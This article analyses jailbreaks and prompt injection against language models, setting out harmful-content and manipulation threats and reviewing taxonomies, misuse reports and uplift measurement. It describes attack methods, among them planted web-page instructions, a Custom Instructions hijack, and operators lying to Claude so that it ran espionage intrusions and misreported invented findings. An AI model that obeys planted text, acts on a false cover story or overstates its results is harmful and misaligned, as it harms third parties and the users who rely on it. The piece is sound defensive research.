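# What jailbreaks of language models are for: harmful content, manipulated assistants, and what each threat means for research

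## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the two threats

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer theirs to the public as chatbots and rent them to other firms to build products on.

People attack language models for two main purposes. In the harmful-content threat, the attacker is the user and wants content or help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. The people harmed are usually third parties who never used the model. In the manipulation threat, the attacker wants to change what a deployed assistant says or does for someone else. A deployed assistant is a product built on a language model that serves users, such as an AI search engine, a shop's chatbot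 or a program that sorts and answers email. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page so that an AI search engine recommends a fraudulent shop. This attacker wants people to trust the recommendation and doesn't need any content that the model should refuse.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection (attacks that slip an outsider's instructions into an application) share many techniques, so it's easy to read a paper on one and draw conclusions about the other. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, coded 120 studies of the security of language models sold as online services. They found that each line of research makes its own assumptions about who is malicious. Work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while work on prompt injection assumes a malicious third party and a harmless user. Researchers rarely set out these assumptions within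 a common description of the system, which makes it hard to judge which risks a given product is protected against.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it scraped from the internet. It picks up whatever the collection holds, including information about chemistry and fraud, but nothing at this stage teaches it to refuse requests. The developer then trains the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the examples and comparisons favour declining dangerous requests, the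 chat model learns to decline them, a process called refusal training.

Refusal training changes what a model tends to say but leaves much of what it learned in place. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that attackers can target these interventions to restore harmful capabilities. It traces manual jailbreaks to two weaknesses. First, a request can take a form that the model learned to understand in pre-training but rarely encountered in refusal training. Second, the developer trained the model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. These aims can conflict, and an attacker can frame a request so that the model complies. In automated jailbreaks, software searches for an input that works, or a second language model writes and revises the attempts.

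Developers therefore add other defenses around the model. One is a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. NIST warns that classifiers can also be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Developers also monitor use. They log what users do, look for signs of abuse and ban accounts, sometimes with identity checks to make bans harder to evade. All of these measures against misuse, including refusal training, are called safeguards.

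A developer can monitor use and ban users only if it runs the model, as it does with a closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produced) and run or modify it without the developer's involvement.

A narrow jailbreak works on a few requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a test counts as successful. This number is easy to misread because a low rate can still give a persistent attacker a high chance of success. Suppose a method works on 5% of attempts and, for simplicity, that attempts are independent. An attacker who can make 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92. If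 the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance drops to 40%. The same jailbreak is therefore much more useful against a service that doesn't monitor its users.

### Five questions about an attacker

Security engineers describe such situations with a threat model, a statement of what kind of attacker a defence has to stop. It answers five questions:

1. Who attacks?
2. What do they want?
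3. What access do they have?
4. Who suffers the harm?
5. What would the attacker do if this attack were not available?

The published schemes for language models cover the first three questions well. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Zhou and colleagues list six classes of adversary and describe who they are, what access they have, which system boundary they cross and what they typically want. Neither scheme covers the fifth question, even though it separates the two threats most sharply.

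| Question | Harmful-content threat | Manipulation threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | Usually an outsider; sometimes a user who works against the company behind the product |
| What do they want? | Content or help that the model should refuse | A change in what a deployed assistant says or does for someone else |
| What access do they have? | An account and a text box; with an open-weight model, the parameters too | Control of a web page, email or file that the assistant reads; sometimes a stolen account, or the assistant's own chat window |
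| Who suffers the harm? | Usually third parties, later and elsewhere; sometimes the user; sometimes nobody | The person who relies on the assistant, or the company that runs it |
| What would the attacker do otherwise? | Use search engines, books, accomplices or another model, including one they can download | Fall back on older tricks such as phishing; a different model is no substitute |

The last row shows that the two threats differ in whether the attacker needs a particular model. Someone who wants a recipe for something dangerous can use any model that supplies it, and if one refuses, they may find it through another model or in a library. What matters then is uplift, meaning what the model adds to the attacker's ability beyond the tools and information already available. But to read a particular company's email, an attacker needs the assistant that has access to that mailbox. A model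 on their own computer that follows every instruction is no use to them, except perhaps for practice.

The table's fourth row is a simplification. In *Beware EviLLM*, a study of attacks on AI coding tools, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) observe that many jailbreaks have no clear victim. They write that the attacker and the target are frequently the same user, which makes the consequences for other people less direct and harder to evaluate. Their examples of what jailbreakers ask for include instructions for crimes, know-how for cyberattacks, hate speech and pornography, and the victims differ in each case. A user who extracts pornography for private use has broken the developer's rule but may have hurt nobody. Hate speech hurts people only if the user publishes it, and malware only if the user gets it to work and puts it on somebody's machine. Criminals do use language models for malware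 and phishing, as Ryu and colleagues acknowledge, adding that other factors affect how much damage results.

A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed. Showing that it leads to harm also requires an argument about what the user does next and what they could have done anyway. The manipulation threat requires much less of this argument, because once an assistant has sent someone's tax return to a stranger, there is an identifiable victim.

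### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The operator is the company or person who builds a product on a model and sets its instructions, usually in a system prompt, a block of text the application puts before every conversation. A shop's system prompt might confine the model to questions about orders and returns. The user's messages come next, followed by whatever the assistant fetches to answer them, such as web pages, emails or files. Zhou and colleagues treat these three sources as levels of privilege, with the operator at the top and fetched material at the bottom. They point out that current models have nothing that enforces this ranking, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of text.

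An attacker can type an injection into the chat or plant it in material the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. The second method is called indirect prompt injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in whose rules the attacker breaks. A jailbreak gets the model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection breaks the operator's or user's rules, and the resulting act may be entirely ordinary. For example, the developer of an email assistant wants it to forward emails, so forwarding one for an attacker is wrong only because of who asked. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a page by the testing-tool vendor Promptfoo, credits the programmer Simon Willison with drawing a similar distinction in 2024 between jailbreaks, which target the model and its safety training, and prompt injection, which targets the application around it. According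 to Promptfoo, security practitioners find this distinction more useful for building defences than treating the two as one problem. That's plausible, since an engineer can use it to identify which component failed.

It does not tell anyone which threat they face. It's tempting to pair jailbreaks with harmful content and prompt injection with manipulation, and in the textbook examples the pairs do match. They come apart easily:

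- An outsider plants text in a web page so that an AI search engine will write a phishing message to the person using it. The developer trained the model not to write phishing messages, so the planted text has to carry a jailbreak as well. The threat is manipulation.
- A user wants instructions for a poison and tries a shop's chatbot, hoping for weaker safeguards. Before anything else they have to displace the operator's instruction to talk only about orders. That is prompt injection, in the service of the harmful-content threat.
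- A user puts the offending instructions in a document and uploads it to their own assistant. The text takes the indirect route, yet no outsider is involved and nobody has deceived the user.

Ryu and colleagues built an attack that combines all of these. ChatGPT's Custom Instructions setting lets users describe how it should behave, and adds that text to every prompt. The researchers supposed that a criminal had bought a programmer's stolen password and used this setting to ask for code with security holes. As of June 2025, ChatGPT did not notify users when the setting changed, even if the change came from a computer on another continent. The attacker's text overrode the programmer's wishes, so this was prompt injection, though it arrived through the victim's own settings. When ChatGPT did not readily write insecure code, a mild jailbreak was enough. In a test with eight participants, seven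 did not notice the holes. In a second version, a malicious browser extension altered the code instead, and ten of thirteen participants missed the holes. Both samples were small, and most participants were graduate students with security training working on set tasks in a laboratory, so the proportions may not hold for working programmers. The attack has a clear attacker, victim and motive, and it belongs to the manipulation threat whether it is called prompt injection or a jailbreak.

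### How MITRE, NIST and OWASP draw the lines

Three organisations publish the reference schemes that security teams most often use, and each cuts the territory in a different place.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines a jailbreak by its effect, which is to make the model ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails. An attacker can do this with a prompt or by altering the model's parameters, so an open-weight model that someone has retrained to stop refusing also counts as jailbroken. It does not count under the narrower definition used here, where a jailbreak is an input. MITRE gives two broad reasons for jailbreaking a model. Attackers may want it to reveal information or generate harmful content,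 or they may want to invoke tools and perform actions for their own purposes, so the entry covers cases of both threats.

NIST first classifies attacks by who carries them out. A direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user, and a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in a resource that the system reads, and NIST notes that the primary user is often the one harmed. NIST uses a separate term, fine-tuning circumvention, for altering a model's parameters to remove refusals. This is the most careful of the three schemes, but NIST doesn't follow it consistently. Its glossary makes every jailbreak direct, while its chapter on indirect prompt injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques that third parties use. The inconsistency shows the problem with defining a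 technique by who uses it, since other kinds of attacker can use it too.

NIST comes closest to the two threats in another part of its scheme, the list of attackers' objectives. It lists four for systems that generate content: making the system unavailable, making it work against its intended purpose (an integrity violation), extracting private information, and enabling misuse, which means circumventing the owner's restrictions on how people may use the system. Enabling misuse corresponds roughly to the harmful-content threat, and the other three correspond roughly to the manipulation threat. NIST states that the same technique can serve different goals, and lists some attacks several times for that reason.

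OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, uses the broadest definition of prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of it and lists harmful content, unauthorised access and influence over critical decisions among the possible results. This makes some sense for OWASP's readers, who build applications. They can't retrain the model they rent, and whether or not the attack is a jailbreak, an input has made the model do something they didn't intend. The new edition, OWASP (2026), published in August, still has no separate entry for jailbreaks among its ten categories, judging by the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

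These differences change what a statistic means. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection heads the 2026 list for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents. OWASP's 2025 definition of prompt injection also covers a teenager who coaxes a chatbot into swearing, so a reader used to NIST's definition could mistakenly take the ranking to be only about hijacked assistants. Before comparing two figures for "prompt injection" or "jailbreaks", a reader has to find out which definition each uses, and then still ask the five questions.

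### Four cases

**A user asks for weapon instructions.** A person with an ordinary account words a request so that a commercial model explains how to build a weapon, against the developer's rules. The user is the attacker, and third parties would suffer if the user built the weapon. This is a jailbreak that poses the harmful-content threat, and all three organisations would recognise it, even if OWASP files it under prompt injection. The size of the danger remains an open question because it depends on the uplift.

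**A web page makes an assistant forward files.** Someone asks their assistant to summarise a page. Text on the page instructs the assistant to send the person's files to a stranger, and it does. This is an example of the manipulation threat, carried out through indirect prompt injection. The user did nothing wrong and may never find out. NIST describes a similar case in which a model built into an email program forwards certain messages to an inbox that the attacker controls. A model that passes every test of whether it refuses to give weapon instructions can still be manipulated in this way.

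In 2023 a customer typed instructions to the chatbot on a car dealer's website until it "agreed" to sell a car for one dollar. This resembles the weapon case in that the user is the attacker, the attack goes through the chat window, and no third party has planted anything. But the content is harmless, and any model will write a sentence offering a car for a dollar if asked to for a short story. The chatbot broke the dealer's rule, and only the dealer, if anyone, stood to lose from it.

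The case fits two of NIST's objectives, so they don't settle which threat it belongs to. The customer got round the owner's restrictions, which is enabling misuse, and made the system work against its intended purpose, which is an integrity violation. The definition of the manipulation threat doesn't fit perfectly either, since it covers what an assistant does "for someone else" and this chatbot was answering the attacker. But it was answering on the dealer's behalf, and the dealer was relying on it to do so properly. The fifth question decides the case, because no other model could have replaced this one. A model on the customer's own laptop can't make offers in a dealer's name. The case therefore falls under the manipulation threat, with the operator as the victim and the user as the attacker. The usual picture of prompt injection research leaves out this combination because it assumes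 a harmless user and a malicious outsider.

**A user sets an agent to attack a third party.** An agent is an assistant that can act through tools, such as by sending email, running code or buying things. Suppose a user gets past an agent's refusals and has it break into a stranger's server. The word "content" fits badly here because the user wants the agent to carry out the attack, not write a text. The harm is immediate and the victim is identifiable, as in the case of the forwarded files. MITRE accordingly lists invoking tools separately from generating harmful content.

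Even so, the five questions have the same answers as in the weapon case. The attacker is the user, who wants help that the model should refuse, and the victim is an outsider. If this agent refuses, another agent or an open-weight model connected to the same hacking tools might help. The case falls under the harmful-content threat, which covers help as well as content.

That verdict depends on whose access the agent uses. Here the user supplied the account and the tools. The verdict would change if the agent belonged to a company and had a login to its customer database, and a visitor to the company's website talked it into copying out the records. NIST warns of this kind of attack, in which a user of an agent may manipulate its tools and compromise the system behind it. The visitor needs this particular agent because it has the login, so the case falls under the manipulation threat, like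 the car dealer example. Some cases fall under both threats. If the visitor has the company's agent send threatening messages to an outsider from the company's address, the outsider is harmed by help that the model should have refused, and the company is harmed because its assistant took orders from the wrong person.

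## What people seek from jailbroken commercial models

Nobody has counted what people want when they jailbreak commercial models. Researchers can collect jailbreaks posted online, but most are reusable templates with the request left blank. Developers can read the requests but publish only selected cases. The remaining evidence comes from a survey and press reports, and both are incomplete.

### Jailbreaks that people shared online

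In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' labels. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and the researchers concluded that most of these people were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

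The collection doesn't show what share of jailbreakers wanted pornography and what share wanted malware. Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording, and the groups they describe correspond to techniques, such as giving the model a new persona. The same jailbreak works for a phishing email and for a dirty joke. A few jailbreaks do indicate what their writers wanted. Those in one group demand profanity in every sentence. When the researchers used a prompt from another group to ask ChatGPT for campaign emails, it refused, saying that its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires", so whoever wrote that prompt presumably wanted sexual role-play.

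To test the jailbreaks, the researchers picked 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, rather than using requests from users. Averaged over six models, the jailbreaks worked best for political lobbying (86%), legal opinions (79%) and pornography (76%). These figures only show how often the models answered GPT-4's questions, so they don't rank what jailbreakers want.

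The control runs are more useful. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions and 77% of the pornography questions, but only 5% of those about illegal activity and under 1% of those about fraud. So even in 2023, people could get a good deal of forbidden content just by asking. All of these numbers are out of date. A single OpenAI update to GPT-3.5, in November 2023, cut the average success rate of the main groups of jailbreaks from 67% to 10%, and developers have long since replaced the models.

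Public collections of jailbreaks also probably overrepresent hobbyists. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks on public sites because they feared detection, and someone who makes money from a working jailbreak has even more reason to keep it private.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, ran into the same gap. They collected 448 jailbreaks, many from the same websites, and wrote 161 requests of their own to go with them:

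| Type of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 37 | 23% |
| Hate speech | 37 | 23% |
| Sensitive information | 26 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 23 | 14% |
| Explicit content | 20 | 12% |
| Malware | 18 | 11% |

These shares reflect how the team brainstormed. Each author proposed questions based on OpenAI's policies, and the group voted on which to keep.

Yu and colleagues also watched 92 people try to jailbreak GPT-3.5, but the experiment doesn't show what people would ask for on their own, because everyone was given the same task. They had to get the model to write a believable fake news story, a task chosen because police had recently arrested someone for using ChatGPT that way. The experiment does show that people with little experience could jailbreak the models of the time. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by asking directly for the story, and all of these attempts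 failed. Several then succeeded by disguising their purpose.

### What users say they were doing

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter of them, 231 people, said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. They could give more than one reason, and 129 said they were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another felt that the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

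Grosse and Ebert wonder whether most of this should be called "jailbreaking" and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may fit better. Their doubt is reasonable, partly because their definition is so broad that it includes anyone who tried to get round a refusal, even by just rephrasing the question.

The survey is much weaker evidence about criminals. The three motives it listed are all respectable, so a fraudster would have had to tick "specific information" or admit to fraud unprompted. The researchers didn't ask what the information was. Even if one weekly user in 10,000 were planning a serious crime, a random sample of 906 would have a 91% chance of containing none of them. The survey supports the claim that many jailbreakers are curious or bored, but it provides almost no evidence about the few who could do great damage. A better way to study them is to start from known misuse and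 check whether a jailbreak was involved.

### Misuse in the press, 2023 to 2024

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 191 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Two researchers read each report and noted the tactics used and, where they could infer it, the goal.

| Goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 26.5% |
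| Making money from products or services | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 6.4% |
| Extending the reach of a message or brand | 3.6% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 1.6% |
| Child abuse | 1.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 1.2% |
| Other or unclear | 6.0% |

Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of cases, but the table they come from counts tactics. It has 249 entries for 191 cases, so a scam that combined two tactics is counted twice. The ranking is probably sound, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

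Jailbreaking appears four times in the dataset, each time by researchers demonstrating a weakness. In nearly nine in ten cases, people used a generator for what it was built to do, without attacking an AI system. The team found only two real-world attacks on AI systems, one to stop developers from scraping copyrighted work and one to give users an uncensored chatbot.

The study by Marchal and colleagues may have missed criminal uses of jailbreaks. They warn that jailbreaks may be happening without publicity. A journalist who finds a fake video, for example, can rarely find out what its maker typed. The study also covers all kinds of generative AI, and text accounts for only 78 of the 258 links it draws between tactics and media. The rest involve images, audio and video. The study also ends before agents came into wide use.

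### What developers can see

Developers can read what their users typed, so their reports are the best available evidence for 2025 and 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The two counts aren't comparable, because one network can use many accounts.

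The developers' reports are also incomplete. Developers can report only the abuse they detect, and they have some freedom to choose which cases to publish. Their investigators look for organised operations, so a lone user who jailbreaks a chatbot for pornography is unlikely to appear in their reports. They also lose sight of an operation when it moves to another company's product. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. In a case from OpenAI's October 2025 report, a propaganda operation that probably came from Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but would have had to look elsewhere for the videos.

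### Sexual content and images of real people

Most of the documented cases of sexual abuse involve image and video generators. Marchal and colleagues count 22 uses of generative AI to make sexual images of adults without their consent, 11 for profit and eight for harassment. Some people sold explicit fakes of celebrities, and others ran paid services that "undress" people in photographs. The victims in the harassment cases were all female and included high-school students whose bullies circulated faked nudes. The study also records nine uses for sexual material involving children.

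None of these entries involves a jailbreak. Customers of a paid undressing service have no refusal to get past, because the service exists to make the images they want. These entries don't rule out jailbreaks of mainstream image generators, because the press sees only the picture, not the prompt that produced it.

There is less evidence about sexual text. The shared jailbreaks suggest that some people wanted it, and the 2023 tests show that the models of the time often wrote it without a jailbreak. Wanting sexual text may well be among the most common reasons for jailbreaking a chatbot, but no source here gives a figure.

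### Fraud

Romance scammers need a steady supply of affectionate messages, often in a language they write badly. Three of the eight entries in the contents list of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) highlights romance scams and fake legal services. Earlier, OpenAI had described a criminal network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work more efficiently and without errors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud.

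Scammers can get most of this text without a jailbreak. Chatbots should write love letters, translations and job applications, and whether these are fraudulent depends on who sends them and why. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 refused almost every question about fraud because the questions were openly about fraud, but a scammer can request a text without mentioning its purpose.

A scammer who asks for a love letter without mentioning the scam isn't jailbreaking the model under the definition used here, since no developer trains a model to refuse love letters. Inventing a cover story to get past a refusal is a jailbreak. Many cases fall in between, such as a fraudster who mentions a fictitious law firm before the model has objected to anything. Readers often can't tell from a summary alone whether a case was a jailbreak.

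Marchal and colleagues describe a much larger scam, in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after scammers faked several of his coworkers on a video call. The scam worked because he trusted what he saw, and a chatbot that refused every harmful request would not have prevented it either.

### Propaganda

Influencing opinion was the most common goal in the DeepMind study, and it accounts for four of the eight entries in OpenAI's February 2026 list. One of the four concerns what OpenAI calls China's "cyber special operations". Help Net Security reproduces an image from OpenAI's report that shows six tweets from six X accounts. Their text matched a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. In June 2025, OpenAI had also reported comment spam, apparently from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran.

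A short political comment is ordinary text. Those six were deceptive because one operator posted them as six people, which the model could not detect from a request for some comments. A jailbreak becomes necessary when the request itself reveals the deception, as when the novices in Yu and colleagues' study asked outright for fake news, but a propagandist has no reason to phrase a request that way.

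Some of the newer cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's 2026 report gives surveillance its own heading, but surveillance isn't among the 14 goals in the DeepMind study. According to WDBO (2026), a local news outlet, the misusers in Anthropic's report range from spyware vendors to state-sponsored groups that spread propaganda. A spyware vendor is a business, and much of what it asks for is presumably ordinary programming.

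### Malware and intrusion

When someone asks for malware, the output itself is harmful, so a model has a better chance of recognising the harm. In 2023, GPT-3.5 answered only 9% of Shen and colleagues' malware questions without a jailbreak. But much hacking looks just like the work of security testers, whom developers want their models to help.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The same report describes ransomware that a criminal with only basic coding skills made with AI and put up for sale. Anthropic later said that the extortion attacker began with stolen access to the victims' networks and that people directed the operation throughout. Three months after the August report, the company described another operation in which people did much less of the work.

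### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, banned accounts as it found them and notified the victims. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

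The operators built a framework that connected several instances of Claude to hacking tools, most of them standard and free to download. A person named a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened, copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. It kept notes throughout so the operators could resume after a break. Anthropic thinks the operators also gave other teams continuing access to the systems.

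To get this past Claude's refusals, the operators lied to it about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse attacks like this one, so the campaign required a jailbreak. Unlike in the jailbreaks people post online, the individual tasks would have been legitimate for a security firm with its client's permission. Refusal training failed because Claude acted on the false story. Monitoring eventually detected the attackers because their activity was sustained, but this came too late for some of the victims.

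Anthropic estimates from the volume and speed of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to steal. The estimate is a share of labour, and humans still made most of the important decisions, such as choosing the targets and deciding when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in.

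Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic published no technical indicators for this case, such as addresses or file signatures that other defenders could look for in their own logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution and the percentages on trust. The company writes that the case probably reflects how attackers use other frontier models too, but acknowledges that it can only see Claude. It also warns that less experienced groups could now mount attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this case is poor evidence for it, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

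If the account is right, the operators jailbroke a commercial model to have it carry out attacks for hours, against many targets at once. The campaign still belongs to the harmful-content threat, but a test of whether a model will explain an attack may not show whether it will carry one out.

### Weapons

Weapons come up often in discussions of jailbreaks but hardly at all in the older records of misuse. The DeepMind study has four entries under terrorism and extremism, and all of them involve fake personas or mass-produced content, not help with building a weapon.

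Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists biological misuse among its seven areas of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that some people tried to use Claude for weapons software. According to WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

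These cases show that there is demand, but they are weaker evidence that jailbreaks meet it, because a developer can ban someone for a request that its model refused. Someone who asked for help making a virus more harmful may not have received it, or may not have been able to use it in a laboratory. A maker of conventional weapons might not need a jailbreak, because software that steers a drone or recognises an object in a video has many peaceful uses and a model might write it on request. The developer would then have to work out who the customer is.

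### Why safety tests ask for other things

Safety tests mostly start from a list of what developers forbid. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) lists the 26 categories of one such test, AIRBench-2024, which include weapons, hate speech and child harm, but also academic dishonesty and "disempowering workers". Fraudulent schemes are a single category, so a tester who averages over the categories gives fraud the same weight as academic dishonesty. Shen and colleagues' 13 scenarios have a similar problem, since they include legal, financial and health advice, which people mostly seek in good faith.

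It makes sense to test this way because a developer that bans 26 kinds of content wants to know whether each ban holds, regardless of how often people try to break it. A test of refusals also needs requests that the model clearly ought to refuse. It can't include a romance scammer's request for a love letter, because a model that refused it would fail everyone else who wants one. The most common forms of misuse are therefore mostly missing from these tests, and a model could score perfectly and remain just as useful for scams and propaganda.

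Tests need not copy the misuse reports, because the severity of an attack matters as well as its frequency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI-assisted scams take $1,000 each from 100,000 victims a year, for a total of $100 million. Suppose also that each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that a jailbroken model enables an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from such an attack is also $100 million a year. If the chance is really one in 1,000, the expected loss is ten times that of the scams, and if it's one in 100,000, it is a tenth.

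Misuse reports can help with the first estimate, because scams are common enough to count. They can't help much with the second, because we would expect a few years without a catastrophe at any of those three probabilities. Two people can therefore read the same reports and sensibly disagree about priorities. Someone who trusts the record will worry about fraud, propaganda and sexual images, which often don't require a jailbreak, while someone who worries about the rare disaster will want to know whether a jailbreak could help cause one, even if nobody has managed it yet.

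Different uses of jailbreaks also need different measurements. Yu and colleagues scored each jailbreak in two ways. The first score is the share of answers in which the model didn't refuse outright, even if the answer was useless. For the second, they asked the model each question five times, rated the answers for detail from 0 to 3, and averaged the highest rating for each question. The first score describes typical behaviour, which is relevant to anyone producing harmful text in bulk. The second is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one good answer and can keep trying. But it measures only detail, and a detailed answer can be wrong or repeat what any library holds. For severe harms, researchers also need to measure uplift, which is how much the model helps an attacker beyond what other sources already offer, and neither score does this.

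## How much a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's means

To measure uplift, we compare an attacker's chance of success with the jailbroken model to the same attacker's chance with the best alternative, which might be a search engine, a textbook or another model:

uplift = P(success with the jailbroken model) − P(success with the best alternative)

How much a jailbroken model helps depends on the attacker as well as the model. An expert may already know a correct answer, and a complete novice may be unable to follow it, so the people who gain most are probably somewhere in between.

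### A complete bypass with almost no uplift

Suppose an attacker has to find correct instructions for a dangerous project and then carry them out by hand. The numbers here are invented. With search engines and textbooks, the attacker has an 80% chance of finding correct instructions. Even with those instructions, they have only a 5% chance of completing the manual work. Their overall chance of success is 80% of 5%, or 4%.

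The attacker then finds a universal jailbreak that makes a commercial model answer every question.

| What the attacker uses | Chance of correct instructions | Chance of carrying them out | Overall chance | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 80% | 5% | 4% | (baseline) |
| Jailbroken model that gives instructions | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Jailbroken model that also helps to fix mistakes | 90% | 15% | 13.5% | 9.5 points |

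In the second row, the jailbreak has an attack success rate of 100% but raises the attacker's chance by only half a percentage point, because the attacker already had enough instructions. The third row has the same jailbreak, but the model can also diagnose what went wrong in the workshop, and the uplift is 19 times as large. A test that counts answered requests would give both rows the same score.

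Half a point of uplift can still matter if many people attempt an attack or the possible damage is great, so scales for rating a jailbreak's severity have to include damage as well as uplift.

The comparison also needs a time limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that planning a crime with a search engine takes six weeks and half of those who start give up, while planning it with a model takes an afternoon and nobody gives up. The model then doubles the number of finished plans, even if it gives no information that the search engine couldn't have provided.

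Comparing a jailbroken model with search engines measures what AI adds to an attacker's means. Measuring what the jailbreak adds also requires a comparison with the models the attacker could use without one, including open-weight models. If one of those would work equally well, the jailbreak adds nothing, even if AI adds a great deal.

### Three questions behind one percentage

An attack success rate tends to merge three questions:

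1. Did the model comply?
2. Was the answer correct and usable?
3. Did it add anything to what the attacker could already do?

When a jailbroken model complies, its answer may be wrong, as the GTG-1002 attackers found, or correct but available in a school textbook. Many tests would count both as successful jailbreaks.

Each question is harder to answer than the one before. Almost anyone can see whether a model refused. Checking an answer takes an expert or an answer key, and testing the answer to a very dangerous request may be unsafe. The third question requires a comparison group of people who attempt the same task without the model. Most research on jailbreaks addresses only the first question, and some also addresses the second.

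### Empty jailbreaks and the jailbreak tax

By 2024, many papers reported attack success rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many of these successes gave an attacker little useful help. They wrote 313 forbidden requests and built an automated grader, a language model with a scoring guide. A refusal scores zero. If the model answers, the grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. They found that earlier graders substantially overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judges.

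They also found a reason when they applied jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open-weight model that its makers had trained to comply with everything. Most of the jailbreaks made Dolphin's answers worse. Since Dolphin had no refusals to get past, the jailbreaks themselves had to be the cause.

StrongREJECT clearly improved on counting refusals, but it only partly answers the second question, because a grader without an answer key may accept a convincing but wrong answer.

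In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately jailbroken models answer questions, without asking for anything dangerous. They trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and checked their answers against the key. They tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. The jailbreaks got past the refusals of the models trained to avoid mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss the researchers called the jailbreak tax.

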